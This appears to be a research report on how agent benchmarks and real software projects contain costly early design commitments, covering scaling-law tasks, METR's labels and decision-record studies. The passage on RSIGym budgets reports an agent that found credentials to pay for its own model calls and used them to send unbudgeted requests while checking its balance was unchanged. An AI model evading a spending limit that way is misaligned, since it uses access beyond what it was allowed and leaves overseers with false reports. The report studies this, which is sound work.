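Suppose the best model at 10^16 operations has 1 million parameters. The final model should have about 7 million if the best size grows as the square root of compute, or about 17 million if it grows as compute to the power 0.73. Researchers have published both rates. Between runs at 10^15 and 10^16 operations, the best size would grow by a factor of 3.2 at the first rate and 5.4 at the second. An agent may struggle to tell these apart because loss changes little near the best size.

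Testing over a wider range makes an agent's recommendation for the final run less sensitive to errors in judging growth. If the agent misjudges growth over a tenfold range by a factor of 1.3, its recommendation is off by a factor of about 1.6. The same misjudgment over a hundredfold range puts it off by a factor of only 1.25. Very small runs use little compute but may follow a different law, so the agent also needs some runs near the limit.

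Suppose each run is limited to 10^16 operations and the agent's total budget covers ten runs of that size. A greedy agent uses all ten to look for the lowest loss, and ends with a well-tuned small model but no idea how its settings should change with size. A better plan is to test five model sizes at 10^15 operations, five at 3 × 10^15 and four at 10^16. This uses 60% of the budget and leaves enough for four more full-sized runs. The agent needs results from more than one level because it can learn little from a single level about how the best settings change with scale.

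A mistake does moderate harm at this scale. If the square-root rate is correct and α and β are both 0.3, an agent that builds the 17-million-parameter model does about as well as if it had built the right model with 21% less compute. Over a ten-thousandfold extrapolation, the same error in the rate would waste about 70% of the compute. An agent that remembers the published laws can start from the square-root rate and use its runs to check whether it holds, so it could score well on this task without planning its experiments well.

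Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 models on RE-Bench, especially on the Scaling Law Experiment and one other task. Its total score was still substantially below the level at which Google would re-examine whether the model could dangerously speed up AI research.

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two skills that the task combines, fitting a law and choosing the data for it. It gave eight agent systems 30 problems in which the test runs were larger than any run the agent could study. In one version, the agent received every small-scale result for free. In the other, it had to buy results from a list, each usually priced at the amount of computation it had originally taken. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average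 of the test results.

When data was free, the systems' median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to buy data, the medians fell to 0.24–0.57, and the share of runs that scored zero or below, or gave no usable answer, rose from 11% to 32%. Runs that bought the entire list did about as well as runs that received it for free, so the lower scores came from what the agents chose to buy.

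The agents favoured cheap experiments. One problem offers 173 training runs of image-recognition models in 22 groups, with prices that differ by a factor of 15,000. Buying two cheap runs from each group covers every group but doesn't show how quickly errors fall as training data grows. Only longer, more expensive runs can distinguish between laws that make the same predictions for the cheap ones. Meng and colleagues also tested simple rules for choosing which runs to buy, keeping the form of the law fixed. A rule that sampled each group's whole price range, starting with its cheapest and most expensive runs, did better than one that bought the cheapest runs from every group.

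Spending more did not guarantee a better score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score, 0.57, and typically spent 4% of the cost of the full list, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent 35% and scored 0.51. The benchmark sets no spending limit and does not subtract spending from the score, so agents could have bought everything without penalty. It therefore measures whether agents recognise which evidence they need, but it doesn't make them face the consequences of an early mistake.

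### When a small-scale choice proves expensive

The two growth rates in the example come from the history of large language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to many smaller models. Their results implied that a developer with ten times more compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. The largest models of the next two years fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

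In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and, at a quarter of the size, took less compute to run. DeepMind could not recover the compute used to train Gopher, so correcting the choice took a second run of similar size.

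Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the training steps shrink. Kaplan's group had not adjusted the schedule to the length of each run, and this distorted the comparison between model size and amount of training text. A few extra small runs with schedules matched to their length might have exposed the problem, though in 2020 few people had reason to suspect the schedule. Gopher's designers also considered factors other than Kaplan's law, so it is unclear how much of the loss Kaplan's early fit caused.

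With the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider, and a rate that suits a small model can make a large one fail to train. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed in 2022 how to rescale each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the width grows. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings on one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the full training run. With this method, a team can run dozens of small tests before choosing the settings for a single full-size run.

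Results from small runs transfer less well to a large run that differs in more than size. Wang and colleagues describe a change to Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other research settings, so a simple statistical method predicted that this one would help in a new setting. But the new setting already used Muon, and the change made the model worse. Claude, with no records to copy from, predicted the loss almost exactly.

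## How to check a benchmark task for commitments

A reviewer can see a benchmark task's instructions, starting files and scoring rule, and sometimes records of earlier attempts. These rarely mention commitments, so the reviewer has to find them before estimating how much work each would take to reverse.

### Five questions about a task

1. **Can the agent return to an earlier state?** List everything the agent can change, such as files, databases, running programs and outside services. Then change each one and try to put it back. Files under version control nearly always pass this test, but a sent email does not.
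2. **Does the agent use up anything it cannot replace?** Write down each limit and how much of it a typical action takes. A limit of 100 test runs doesn't matter to an agent that needs ten.
3. **Can an early mistake lower the best score still within reach?** Take a saved copy of a failed attempt from its halfway point, and have a skilled person or a stronger agent finish it with the time and money that remained. Do the same with a successful attempt. If only the successful one leads to full marks, early choices in the other probably did lasting harm.
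4. **Who wrote the starting code?** If the benchmark's authors supplied a working program, they have already settled its architecture, interfaces and data schema, and agents tend to copy what they find. An empty folder leaves these decisions to the agent, unless the instructions prescribe them.
5. **Does anything after submission depend on the design?** In most benchmarks a program scores the work once and nobody uses it again. A poor interface then does no harm, because it never gains any dependants outside the task.

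Restoring files does not recover the time spent on them. An agent that discards six hours of work under an eight-hour limit has two hours left, so a task with perfect version control can still contain decisions that are hard to reverse. The reviewer should list the decisions that much of the later work will rely on and apply the cost formula to each.

METR's eight-hour task of speeding up a trading simulator shows how the answers combine. The agent receives a working Python program and must not change what it does. It can keep a copy of the original and time each new version. METR wrote the starting program, and nothing uses the faster one after scoring. The choice of how to arrange the trading data in the graphics processor's memory could still matter, because all the new code relies on it. Suppose the obvious arrangement has a 0.3 chance of proving too slow, and changing it late takes two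 hours. The greedy choice then loses 36 minutes on average. If 20 minutes of study at the start would reliably identify the right arrangement, the lookahead gain is 16 minutes in an eight-hour task.

### METR's labels

METR has already done part of this check on its own tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their 16 messiness factors to the seven RE-Bench tasks and to 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Two contractors and one researcher judged whether each factor was present. Three of the factors concern commitments:

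- **Resource limited.** The task requires a resource that the agent can use only once and cannot easily replace. Using it wisely must also matter more to success than using the ordinary limits on time, tokens and cost wisely. METR's examples are a limited number of queries to a checking program, and a permanent count of guesses that lowers the score.
- **Not easily resettable.** The agent would find it difficult to return everything that affects success to its starting condition. A task counts as resettable only if the agent can do this without having planned for it, though it may retrace its steps from a record of its actions. The labellers ignored damage from very obvious blunders, such as deleting the whole environment.
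- **Irreversible mistake availability.** There is more than a 20% chance that a fairly weak performer would make a mistake in the first half of their working time that permanently lowers the score they could achieve. METR defines this performer as someone at the 20th percentile of people who know the field but have not seen the task.

A task's messiness score is the number of the 16 factors it has. The mean was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The score is a weak measure of commitments because most of the factors concern other things, such as whether a program does all the scoring, so a task could score 3 without having any of the three factors above.

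In its list of the suite's limitations, METR notes that none of the 66 tasks that take under a minute, and few of the HCAST tasks, noticeably involve using a limited resource efficiently. METR also notes that very few tasks penalize a single mistake, other than submitting an answer too early.

METR says it avoided tasks that leave little room for mistakes, partly to keep down the expected cost of collecting human times. It calculates those times only from successful attempts, so whenever a mistake ruins an attempt, it has to pay someone else to try. Even with forgiving tasks, METR kept only 286 of about 460 HCAST attempts. It also wanted each task to be a unit of work that a person could reliably finish within a time limit, which leaves out much of the context of work in the middle of a larger project. Automatic scoring narrows the tasks further, because a program can score only solutions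 in an expected form.

Two of the exceptions require the agent to guess a hidden function when each probe is costly. They were among the hardest tasks of their length for the models METR tested. METR attributes this to the lack of clear feedback, and poor rationing of probes may also have contributed.

The labels cover only METR's original suite. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. A reviewer cannot assume that mistakes in the added tasks are as easy to recover from as mistakes in the original ones.

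### Traps and lookahead

These three labels work well for finding traps, where a careless step does lasting damage. They are only a proxy for lookahead gain, and they can lead to overestimates or underestimates of it.

Suppose a task is to repair a customer database that has no backup. A hurried person may well run the wrong command and lose records for good, so the irreversible mistake label applies. But copying the database first takes a minute, and careful programmers do it by habit. An agent with the same habit avoids the permanent loss without reasoning about later steps.

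Suppose one long task covers the whole history of the online shop's order function, from the first version to the change to pages. Version control can undo every edit, and nothing runs out. An agent that returned the whole list at first can still get full marks by spending 20 hours updating the 40 callers, if the task allows enough time. None of the three labels applies, yet the lookahead gain is just under five hours.

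The labels also omit the size of the loss. A mistake that lowers the best possible score by 1% counts the same as one that makes success impossible. Because METR set its threshold by a weak performer, a decision that only beginners get wrong gets the same label as one that experts often get wrong. A reviewer can use the labels to pick out tasks for a closer look, but should also search the unlabelled tasks for places where a mistake would mean a lot of rework.

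### Does messiness change the trend?

Critics have used the same labels against METR. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic and cites METR's own list of limitations as evidence. He points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. He thinks this should have been METR's main result, since METR describes the factors as differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones.

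METR's data support his claim about the level of performance. Among HCAST tasks, each extra messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But the pace of improvement looked the same for messier and tidier tasks. Among tasks under an hour long, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

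Neither finding is much evidence about commitments. No task scored above 8, so the messier half is messy only by comparison. Very few tasks in the suite penalize mistakes at all, so the messier ones must be messy mostly in other ways. They also tend to be longer, which accounts for some of the low success rate that Witkin cites. METR acknowledges that it chose factors partly because the models of the time seemed to struggle with them, so the link between messiness and failure may look stronger than it is.

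Features that slow people down do not always make a task harder for agents. In a task about finding a fact in a folder of reports, METR replaced the file names with meaningless ones and made the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question named the report by an abbreviation that did not appear in the files, and o1 often searched for it, found nothing and guessed.

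A reader commenting on Witkin's article asked critics to write down exactly how far they expect METR's results to generalise. One such prediction about commitments is that agents will do worse on tasks with a large lookahead gain than METR's curve implies for tasks of that length. METR's suite has too few suitable tasks to test this.

### GPT-5.4 grades the same tasks

In 2026 a researcher using METR's data had GPT-5.4 regrade the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks to find out why agents do much better on some tasks than others. The model worked inside each task's environment, with the same tools an agent attempting it would have, and judged about 25 factors, most of them yes or no. Four of these help find commitments.

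| Factor | GPT-5.4 answers yes if | What it adds to METR's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap resetting | The agent can reach no state that is hard to recover from | Covers lasting damage and limited queries in one factor |
| No backtracking | The agent is unlikely to have to discard a partly working solution and start on a fundamentally different one | Picks up expensive rework |
| Free choice of architecture | The agent builds something substantial from scratch and can choose among different designs | Shows who makes the early decisions |
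| Decomposability | Every part takes a skilled person less than 5% of the time for the whole task | Picks out long tasks made of many short ones |

The task of fixing 300 style warnings is extremely decomposable, because each warning is a third of a percent of the work. But a task that divides into small parts can still contain a commitment. In a 20-hour build, choosing a format for customer identifiers might take five minutes, and every later part would rely on that format. The most promising candidates for lookahead are tasks where the agent can choose the architecture and will probably have to backtrack. A task that is easy to reset can still qualify, since the agent loses the work it discards.

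The researcher compared each factor with how far agents' success on a task differed from what the task's length predicted, averaging over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The results were mostly null. Only one factor, whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a significant link in the expected direction, and that link was barely significant on one of three measures. The researcher still thinks agents' abilities are uneven. Possible explanations for the null result include vague definitions, grading errors by GPT-5.4, noisy data on how long tasks take humans, and the narrow range of tasks in the suite.

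The result does not show that commitments are harmless to agents. If only a handful of METR's tasks have states that are hard to recover from, the analysis compares that handful with all the rest and could detect only a very large effect. The published write-up does not report how many tasks received each label, so it is also unclear how many tasks METR meant by "few" and "very few".

### What other long benchmarks let an agent commit to

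**Repository issues.** In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a copy of a large open-source project and a report of a problem, and tests check its fix. The maintainers settled the project's architecture before the agent arrived, and nobody builds on its fix afterwards. The agent can try one fix, discard it and try another. Most of the tasks are also short, and raters put only three in the longest category, over four hours.

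Some issues take a long time only because the person is new to the code. On issues from one of METR's repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors probably spent much of the extra time learning how the project worked, which makes a task longer without adding decisions that constrain later work.

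**Long command-line builds.** *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 programming tasks that take an expert over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) on average. The tasks include building projects from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and restructuring code, and they average more than 15,000 lines. Each runs in an isolated container, where the agent can delete its work and start again. A requirements document fixes the functions that the tests will call, but an agent building from scratch still chooses the internal design.

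Starting over takes agents little time because they work much faster than the experts. Their average run lasted between 9 and 30 minutes, depending on the system. A design that would take a person two days to replace might take an agent 15 minutes, but the agent usually cannot tell that the design is wrong because the tests run only at the end.

Two variations on the benchmark help to distinguish bad planning from lasting damage. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 16.7% of the tasks unaided. With a plan written by people, it passed 58.3%. Without the plan, but with the test results and further turns to correct its work, it passed 55%. If early mistakes had permanently ruined its attempts, the test results should have helped much less. Runs with the plan were faster, averaging about 15 minutes compared with about 44 for the corrected runs. That difference overstates how much time the agent could have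 saved by planning better, because the people who wrote the plans could draw on knowledge of a working solution.

Feng and colleagues also stress that steps in some tasks depend on earlier ones. This does not make the earlier steps commitments. For example, a program that needs a running database will fail until the agent starts one, but the agent can start it at any time.

**Research tasks with limits.** RE-Bench gives people eight hours for each task. In several of its tasks, such as making a training script faster, an agent can measure each version and keep the best one. The Scaling Law Experiment is an exception, because the agent has to choose settings for a run much larger than any it can try. Newer research benchmarks also charge for experiments:

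- Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five award-winning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. The main agent had 12 hours and $10 for its language model. It could run the scoring program at any point.
- Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, asked agents to improve a small language model and the program that runs it. Each run had $500 for training, generating data and trying out the model. Once the money runs out, the system refuses further paid work and stops any training in progress.
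- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, asked agents to design a cheap test that scores and ranks language models as expensive benchmarks do. The agent had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trying out questions.

| Benchmark | Who settles the design | What the agent can use up | What depends on the design after submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The project's maintainers | Nothing scarce beyond the run's own limits | One round of tests |
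| LongCLI-Bench | The agent, when it builds from nothing | Nothing scarce beyond the run's own limits | One round of tests |
| ResearchGym | The agent, starting from older methods | 12 hours and $10 | One scoring |
| RSIGym | The agent, starting from a given model and a minimal program | $500 of paid services | One scoring |
| EvalResearchBench | The agent | 3 hours and two budgets of $100 | The cost of testing 13 models |

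EvalResearchBench is the only one of the five in which the agent's design has consequences after the agent has finished. The agent has to freeze its test, and the researchers then run it on 13 models under a total limit of $120, or about $9 per model. Nine agents submitted tests, and Claude Fable 5's test hit the limit before it had assessed every model. The agents could try out their questions on four of the 13 models, so each had enough information to estimate the final cost. This is a real commitment with delayed consequences, though a simple multiplication is enough to avoid exceeding the limit.

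### Do the limits bind?

A budget limit binds if the agent would have done better with a higher limit. To test this, a reviewer can check how much of the budget agents spent, and then rerun some attempts with more.

ResearchGym's agent spent an average of $4.31 on a task's main experiment. The average was $9.66 for the task of matching images with text, so money may have been short there. Scores stopped improving after about nine hours, and they did not improve when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run of each task another 12 hours and $10. Time did limit how many experiments the agent finished. In one run, it completed only 5 of 10 before time ran out, even with a hint about the withheld method.

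Agents in this benchmark also settled on one approach early and then varied its details, although nothing prevented them from switching. In more than 20 attempts at one task, every method followed the same template. A reviewer who sees an agent stay with its first idea should therefore check whether switching would have had any downside.

In RSIGym, spending ranged from 6.5% of the allowance for GPT-6 Sol to 83.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Meng and colleagues repeated four runs with $1,000 instead of $500. Three scored higher, two of them by less than three percentage points. In the fourth, Claude Opus 5 spent about twice as much and scored six points lower. None used up the larger budget. Each setting had a single run, so the differences could be chance, but there is little sign that the $500 budget held the agents back. In eight of ten comparisons, spending more on training produced a model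 that scored lower.

One run came close to its $500 limit because of an early choice. Claude Opus 5, working without internet access, prepared training examples in a format that merged the model's reasoning into its answers. It enlarged its collection from 45 examples to 1,691, but the models it trained and evaluated solved only 3% to 6% of the tasks in its own tests. It eventually traced the problem to the format, which had taught the models not to reason. By the end it had spent $469. Trying two formats on a small batch first might have exposed the mistake for little money. But even the corrected model scored below the one the agent had started with, and a similar run with internet access did no better than its starting model on the same benchmark, so the agent might have failed even with the right format from the start.

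Whether a limit binds depends on the agent as well as the task. GPT-6 Sol left most of its money unspent and submitted some systems without completing a trial evaluation, so it may have stopped too soon. A better researcher might have put all the money to use. The reviewer should therefore test limits with the strongest agent available and repeat the test when a stronger one appears.

An agent may also find a way around the limit. During another RSIGym run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials used to pay for its own thinking, which the $500 budget did not cover. It used them to send requests to about 14 models and confirmed that its balance had not changed. The researchers stopped the run and left it out of their results. If they had not noticed, they would have reported that the experiment budget was limited, although the agent could partly evade the limit.

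### What a small sample can establish

Suppose a reviewer checks all 31 of METR's long tasks and finds no commitment that rewards lookahead. If a share s of similar long tasks contained one, the chance of finding none in 31 would be (1 − s)^31, which falls to 5% when s is about 9%. So at 95% confidence, the reviewer can rule out only shares above about 9%, or one task in eleven.

| Tasks checked, with none found | Largest share not ruled out |
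|---|---|
| 5 (ResearchGym) | 45% |
| 20 (LongCLI-Bench) | 14% |
| 31 (METR's long tasks) | 9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Finding a few tasks with such a commitment would not give a precise estimate either. If 3 of the 31 tasks had one, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2% to 26%.

These figures are correct only if the reviewer never misses a commitment and the tasks are independent. A reviewer who notices only 70% of commitments and finds none in 31 tasks can rule out only shares above 13%. The tasks may not be independent, because METR's 97 original HCAST tasks came from 46 families of similar tasks. If the 31 long tasks came from 15 families, and tasks in the same family always had the same kind of commitments, checking all 31 would be equivalent to checking 15, and a reviewer who missed nothing could rule out only shares above 18%.

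Most importantly, the calculation applies only to tasks chosen in the same way as the sample. METR favoured tasks that a program could score and that people could finish without one mistake ruining the attempt. Checking a thousand more such tasks would make the estimate for METR's suite more precise, but would provide little evidence of how often commitments arise in ordinary projects.

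## How to count commitments in real projects and compare

Ordinary projects have no scoring rule, and most of their decisions leave no written record. To measure how often commitments arise in them, a reviewer needs a unit of counting that applies to both projects and benchmark tasks, and a way to find decisions that went well, not only those people regretted.

### What counts as one decision

Anton Jansen and Jan Bosch proposed in 2005 that a software architecture is a set of design decisions. Their model, as *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) summarises it, gives each decision its own identity and records the dependencies between decisions. This makes the decision the unit to count, however much code it produced. The online shop's programmer made one decision by returning all orders in one list. The 40 callers are its dependants, and an agent that copies the pattern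 into a new function adds another. Two choices count separately if a team could reverse one and keep the other.

*One Size Fits All?* (2026) describes four classes of architectural decisions defined by the software researcher Philippe Kruchten. Existence decisions add a part to the system, such as the shop's deliveries table. Ban decisions rule out a technology or pattern. Property decisions set a rule for the whole system, such as storing all times in UTC. Executive decisions concern process, resources or business constraints. A reviewer who works through the four classes is less likely to overlook bans, which leave no code to find.

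### Where decisions leave traces

An architecture decision record is a short file in which a team writes down one decision, its context and its consequences. According to *Architecture Decision Record*, teams mark a record "proposed" while they discuss it, "accepted" once they agree, and "superseded" when they significantly change or replace the decision. Reviewers can also look for decisions in four other places, and each source distorts the count.

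| Trace | What a reviewer can count | How it distorts the count |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Decisions, and those the team later replaced | Teams write down few decisions, mostly the large ones |
| Schema migrations | Changes to tables and columns | They mix corrections with ordinary growth, and omit facts that nobody stored |
| Major version releases | Announced breaking changes | Teams avoid the changes that would hurt most users |
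| Large refactorings | Restructured code | They mix repairs with planned improvements, and become more common when agents make them cheap |
| Abandoned experiments | Runs that led nowhere | Teams delete many of them, and a failed run may have ruled out a bad option |

Decisions that worked leave little evidence in any of these places. A team that gave its tables 64-bit keys at the start never has to migrate them, so a count of migrations misses that decision. The count also includes migrations that followed bad luck or a sensible shortcut. The first error lowers the count and the second raises it, and nobody knows which is larger.

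The search method also affects the count. *Uncovering Architectural Design Decisions* (2017) reconstructed the decisions behind two open-source systems, Hadoop and Struts, from their issue reports and code changes. The two techniques it used to work out each system's architecture produced different numbers of decisions. The technique that analyses the words in the code found a decision to rename a set of Hadoop's classes and methods, while the technique that follows dependencies between modules missed it. Decisions covered between 2.6 and 4.9 issues on average, so counting issues would overstate the number of decisions.

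### What decision records show

Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub for architecture decision records. Few projects kept them, and about half of those that did had between one and five. de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, studied 921 projects that kept such records and found 5,800 records, or about six per project. About 63% of the records were already marked "accepted" or an equivalent when developers added them, so the files often lack the discussion that led to the decision. This makes a decision harder to assess, because the assessment depends on which options the team considered and what it knew.

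The best figures on reversal come from Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*. They collected 1,060 decision records from 36 projects, about 29 per project, so these teams used records much more than most. Teams had superseded 66 of the records, or 6%. Another 283 had no machine-readable status, and excluding those raises the share to about 8%. The figure probably understates how often teams changed their minds, because a team can change its code and forget to update the record. *Lore* (2026) notes that decision records routinely go out of date. A superseded record also doesn't prove that the original decision was a mistake, since circumstances may have changed unforeseeably.

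Code repositories rarely record how many hours people worked, so converting the 6% to a rate per hour requires a guess. If each of the 36 projects had taken 5,000 hours, an invented figure, the 66 reversals would come to one per 2,700 hours, or one in about 340 eight-hour tasks. At that rate, a sample of 31 tasks would usually contain no reversals.

Sandulu and colleagues also examined which decisions depend on earlier ones. In one of the British government's publishing systems, record 9 has the application store every edition and revision of a document in its own database. This decision depends on record 2, which gave the application a local data store, but record 9 never mentions record 2. Among 58 such links that their annotators classified the same way, 16 were not stated in the records. A reviewer who counted dependants only by following references between records would have missed more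 than a quarter of these links.

They searched for unwritten links in 30 of the 66 cases and found only two or three accepted records that a reversal had left out of date. Teams may mostly reverse decisions that little else depends on, as one would expect if they avoid changes that take a lot of work. If so, the hardest decisions to reverse would be among the 572 still marked "accepted".

Decision records also leave out most small choices. *Lore* gives error handling in a function as an example, and says such choices far outnumber architectural ones and are the most likely to be lost. The shop's order function involved a choice of this kind. Teams also differ in what they write down. In *Exploring the Adoption and Effectiveness of Architecture Decision Records* (Ahmeti, Linder and Wohlrab, 2023), practitioners worried about recording too much or too little.

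### What surveys of technical debt show

Technical debt is a design or way of building software that is convenient now but makes the same work take more effort later. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. The principal is the work needed to repair the design, and the interest is the extra work it causes until someone repairs it. In the cost formula, the principal corresponds to the reversal cost R and the interest to the cost L of living with the decision. The term also covers messy code that nothing else relies on, which a programmer could tidy up at any time.

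*Measure It?* (Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of software staff at two multinational companies and a government research laboratory. More than 18,000 people received the survey, 1,831 started it and 536 answered every question. Of the 544 who ranked 14 possible sources of technical debt on their project, 54% put bad architecture choices in the top three, compared with the 21% expected from random ranking. One respondent's team had built a platform without scalability in mind, and moving it to a single-chip system took about four person-years.

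Ernst and colleagues concluded that people had made most of the decisions behind the debt long before, often deliberately, and that the decisions may have looked correct at the time. Some respondents described needs that nobody had foreseen. Lookahead would have helped with these only if someone could have foreseen them, and the researchers did not ask about that.

The survey measures how many people blame architecture, not how often bad architectural decisions occur. One such decision in ten years could be enough for everyone on a project to rank architecture first. The respondents were probably more interested in technical debt than their colleagues were, and they worked for organisations with large, long-lived systems. When two of the researchers sorted the written answers into categories, their agreement was only 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement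 expected by chance.

Besker, Martini and Bosch (2019), in *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt*, had 43 developers report twice a week for seven weeks how much of their working time technical debt had wasted. The 473 reports gave a mean of 23% and a median of 17%. Six developers lost more than half their time, while the largest group lost less than a tenth. In an earlier survey by the same research group, practitioners in several roles each gave a single estimate, and the average was 36%, so one-off estimates may exaggerate the loss.

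The mean is about nine hours of a 40-hour week, but it covers every kind of debt. Problems with testing had the strongest association with lost time, followed by problems in the code and then in the architecture. The developers compared their work with an ideal system that had no debt. Building that system would have taken extra time, which has to be subtracted from the loss before the rest counts as a gain from lookahead. The same nine-hour loss could also come from one early decision or from a hundred careless functions.

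### What records of agent sessions show

Researchers have collected many real sessions with coding agents, but no study found so far counts the design decisions in them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions for conflicts between developers and agents. It also describes two other large studies relevant to commitments. Tang and colleagues examined 11,579 sessions in code editors and found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start, and instead refine it as they go. The agent therefore often must make its first choices before it knows what the developer wants. Baumann and colleagues examined 6,000 command-line sessions and found that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final commits, the saved versions of a project. Developers and agents thus discard or rewrite much of the code before anyone else can depend on it.

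*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), a laboratory study, came closer to recording decisions. It gave 14 people open-ended programming tasks and compared Claude Code with Aporia, a tool meant to help developers find and state their design decisions. A similar tool could make commitments easier to count in real projects, though people might decide differently when a program repeatedly asks about their choices.

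### A comparison in five steps

No direct measured comparison of commitments in benchmark tasks and real projects has turned up either, although one may exist under another name. A reviewer could make one as follows:

1. **Sample work at random.** Pick stretches of work from project histories without regard to how they turned out, so that the sample includes good decisions. Pick benchmark tasks the same way.
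2. **Measure the hours in the same way.** Use projects whose developers logged their time. Hours from newcomers on one side and experts on the other would distort the rates, because newcomers are much slower, as METR's contractors were.
3. **Have two people list the decisions separately.** They should see only what the team or agent could have known, and learn the outcome afterwards.
4. **Have both judge every decision on the combined list.** For each one, they decide whether it is a commitment and estimate its lookahead gain with the cost formula.
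5. **Report the results per 100 human hours.** Give the number of commitments, the total lookahead gain and the agreement between the two people.

Two people are necessary because even experts miss decisions. For *GADR* (2026), senior evaluators listed 23 architectural decisions from the transcripts of five meetings, and an AI system produced 17 records. These covered about 18 of the 23, since one record can cover several decisions. In two of the meetings, the system also found decisions that the transcript supported but the evaluator had left out. The system made mistakes too, such as recording a tentative idea as an accepted decision.

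### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two coders, Ana and Ben, examine 2,000 hours of work from real projects. Ana lists 180 decisions and Ben lists 160, with 140 on both lists, so together they found 200. Ben found 140 of Ana's 180, or 77.8%. If he found the same share of all decisions, there were about 206 (160 / 0.778), and the two coders missed about six. The true total is probably higher, because decisions that are hard for Ana to spot are likely to be hard for Ben too.

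They then judge all 200. Both call 24 of them commitments, each calls another 8 commitments that the other does not, and both reject the remaining 160. They agree on 184 of 200, or 92%, which sounds better than it is because most decisions are plainly not commitments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder says yes to 16% of the decisions. Two people who did so at random would agree on 73% of them (0.16² + 0.84²), so κ = (0.92 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.70. That is realistic, since the two AI models that labelled data for Sandulu and colleagues scored between 0.66 and 0.86, depending on the task. However, both were Claude models and may have shared biases.

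Ana and Ben also examine 50 benchmark tasks of eight hours each. The table counts only the commitments on which they agree.

| | Real projects | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 2,000 | 400 |
| Commitments | 24 | 8 |
| Commitments per 100 hours | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Total lookahead gain | 120 hours | 2 hours |
| Lookahead gain per 100 hours | 6 hours | 0.5 hours |

The benchmark has more commitments per hour, but thinking ahead is worth 12 times as much in the projects. The difference in rates could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.8 to 1.8 commitments per 100 hours for the projects and 0.9 to 3.9 for the benchmark.

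The weighted figure can also depend heavily on a single case. Suppose that 18 of the 24 project commitments have no lookahead gain, five have a gain of 4 hours each, and one has a gain of 100 hours. If the sample had missed that last one, the projects' gain would have been 1 hour per 100 instead of 6. The reviewer should report the total with and without the largest case, and describe that case in enough detail for readers to check its estimated gain.

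### Costs that arrive after the task ends

Writing the price-list importer for a single supplier loses time only if a second supplier arrives. In a company, that might happen after nine weeks. It can't happen in an eight-hour task that ends when the tests pass, so the single-supplier version is the better choice there. The same decision has a lookahead gain in the company and none in the task, and more careful counting will not change that.

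A reviewer can at least show how much of the difference comes from delay by grouping the project commitments by how soon they caused trouble. Suppose only two of Ana and Ben's cases caused trouble within the next eight hours of work, with a gain of 4 hours each. That is 0.4 hours per 100, close to the benchmark's 0.5. The other 112 hours of gain come from trouble that appeared later, which an eight-hour task could not include unless it compressed time.

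A task compresses time when it gives the agent, within one session, requirements that took months to appear in reality. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 73 such tasks, built from the histories of 53 code repositories. An agent writes the first version of a feature, then extends its own code through one to nine further requests that it has not seen in advance. Across ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of finished features did. Most of the later failures involved errors carried over from earlier stages, which agents rarely noticed, so the drop is mainly evidence about undetected bugs. The instructions for each stage also specify function names and signatures, which settles much of the interface.

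This kind of compression also overstates how often features grow. The benchmark needs at least two stages, so it includes only features that developers later extended. In real projects, many features never change after their first version, and an agent that always builds for future growth would waste time on them. A reviewer who uses such tasks to estimate lookahead gain should check how often features in the same repositories grew. Compressed tasks also lack outside users.

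### Real projects may have few commitments too

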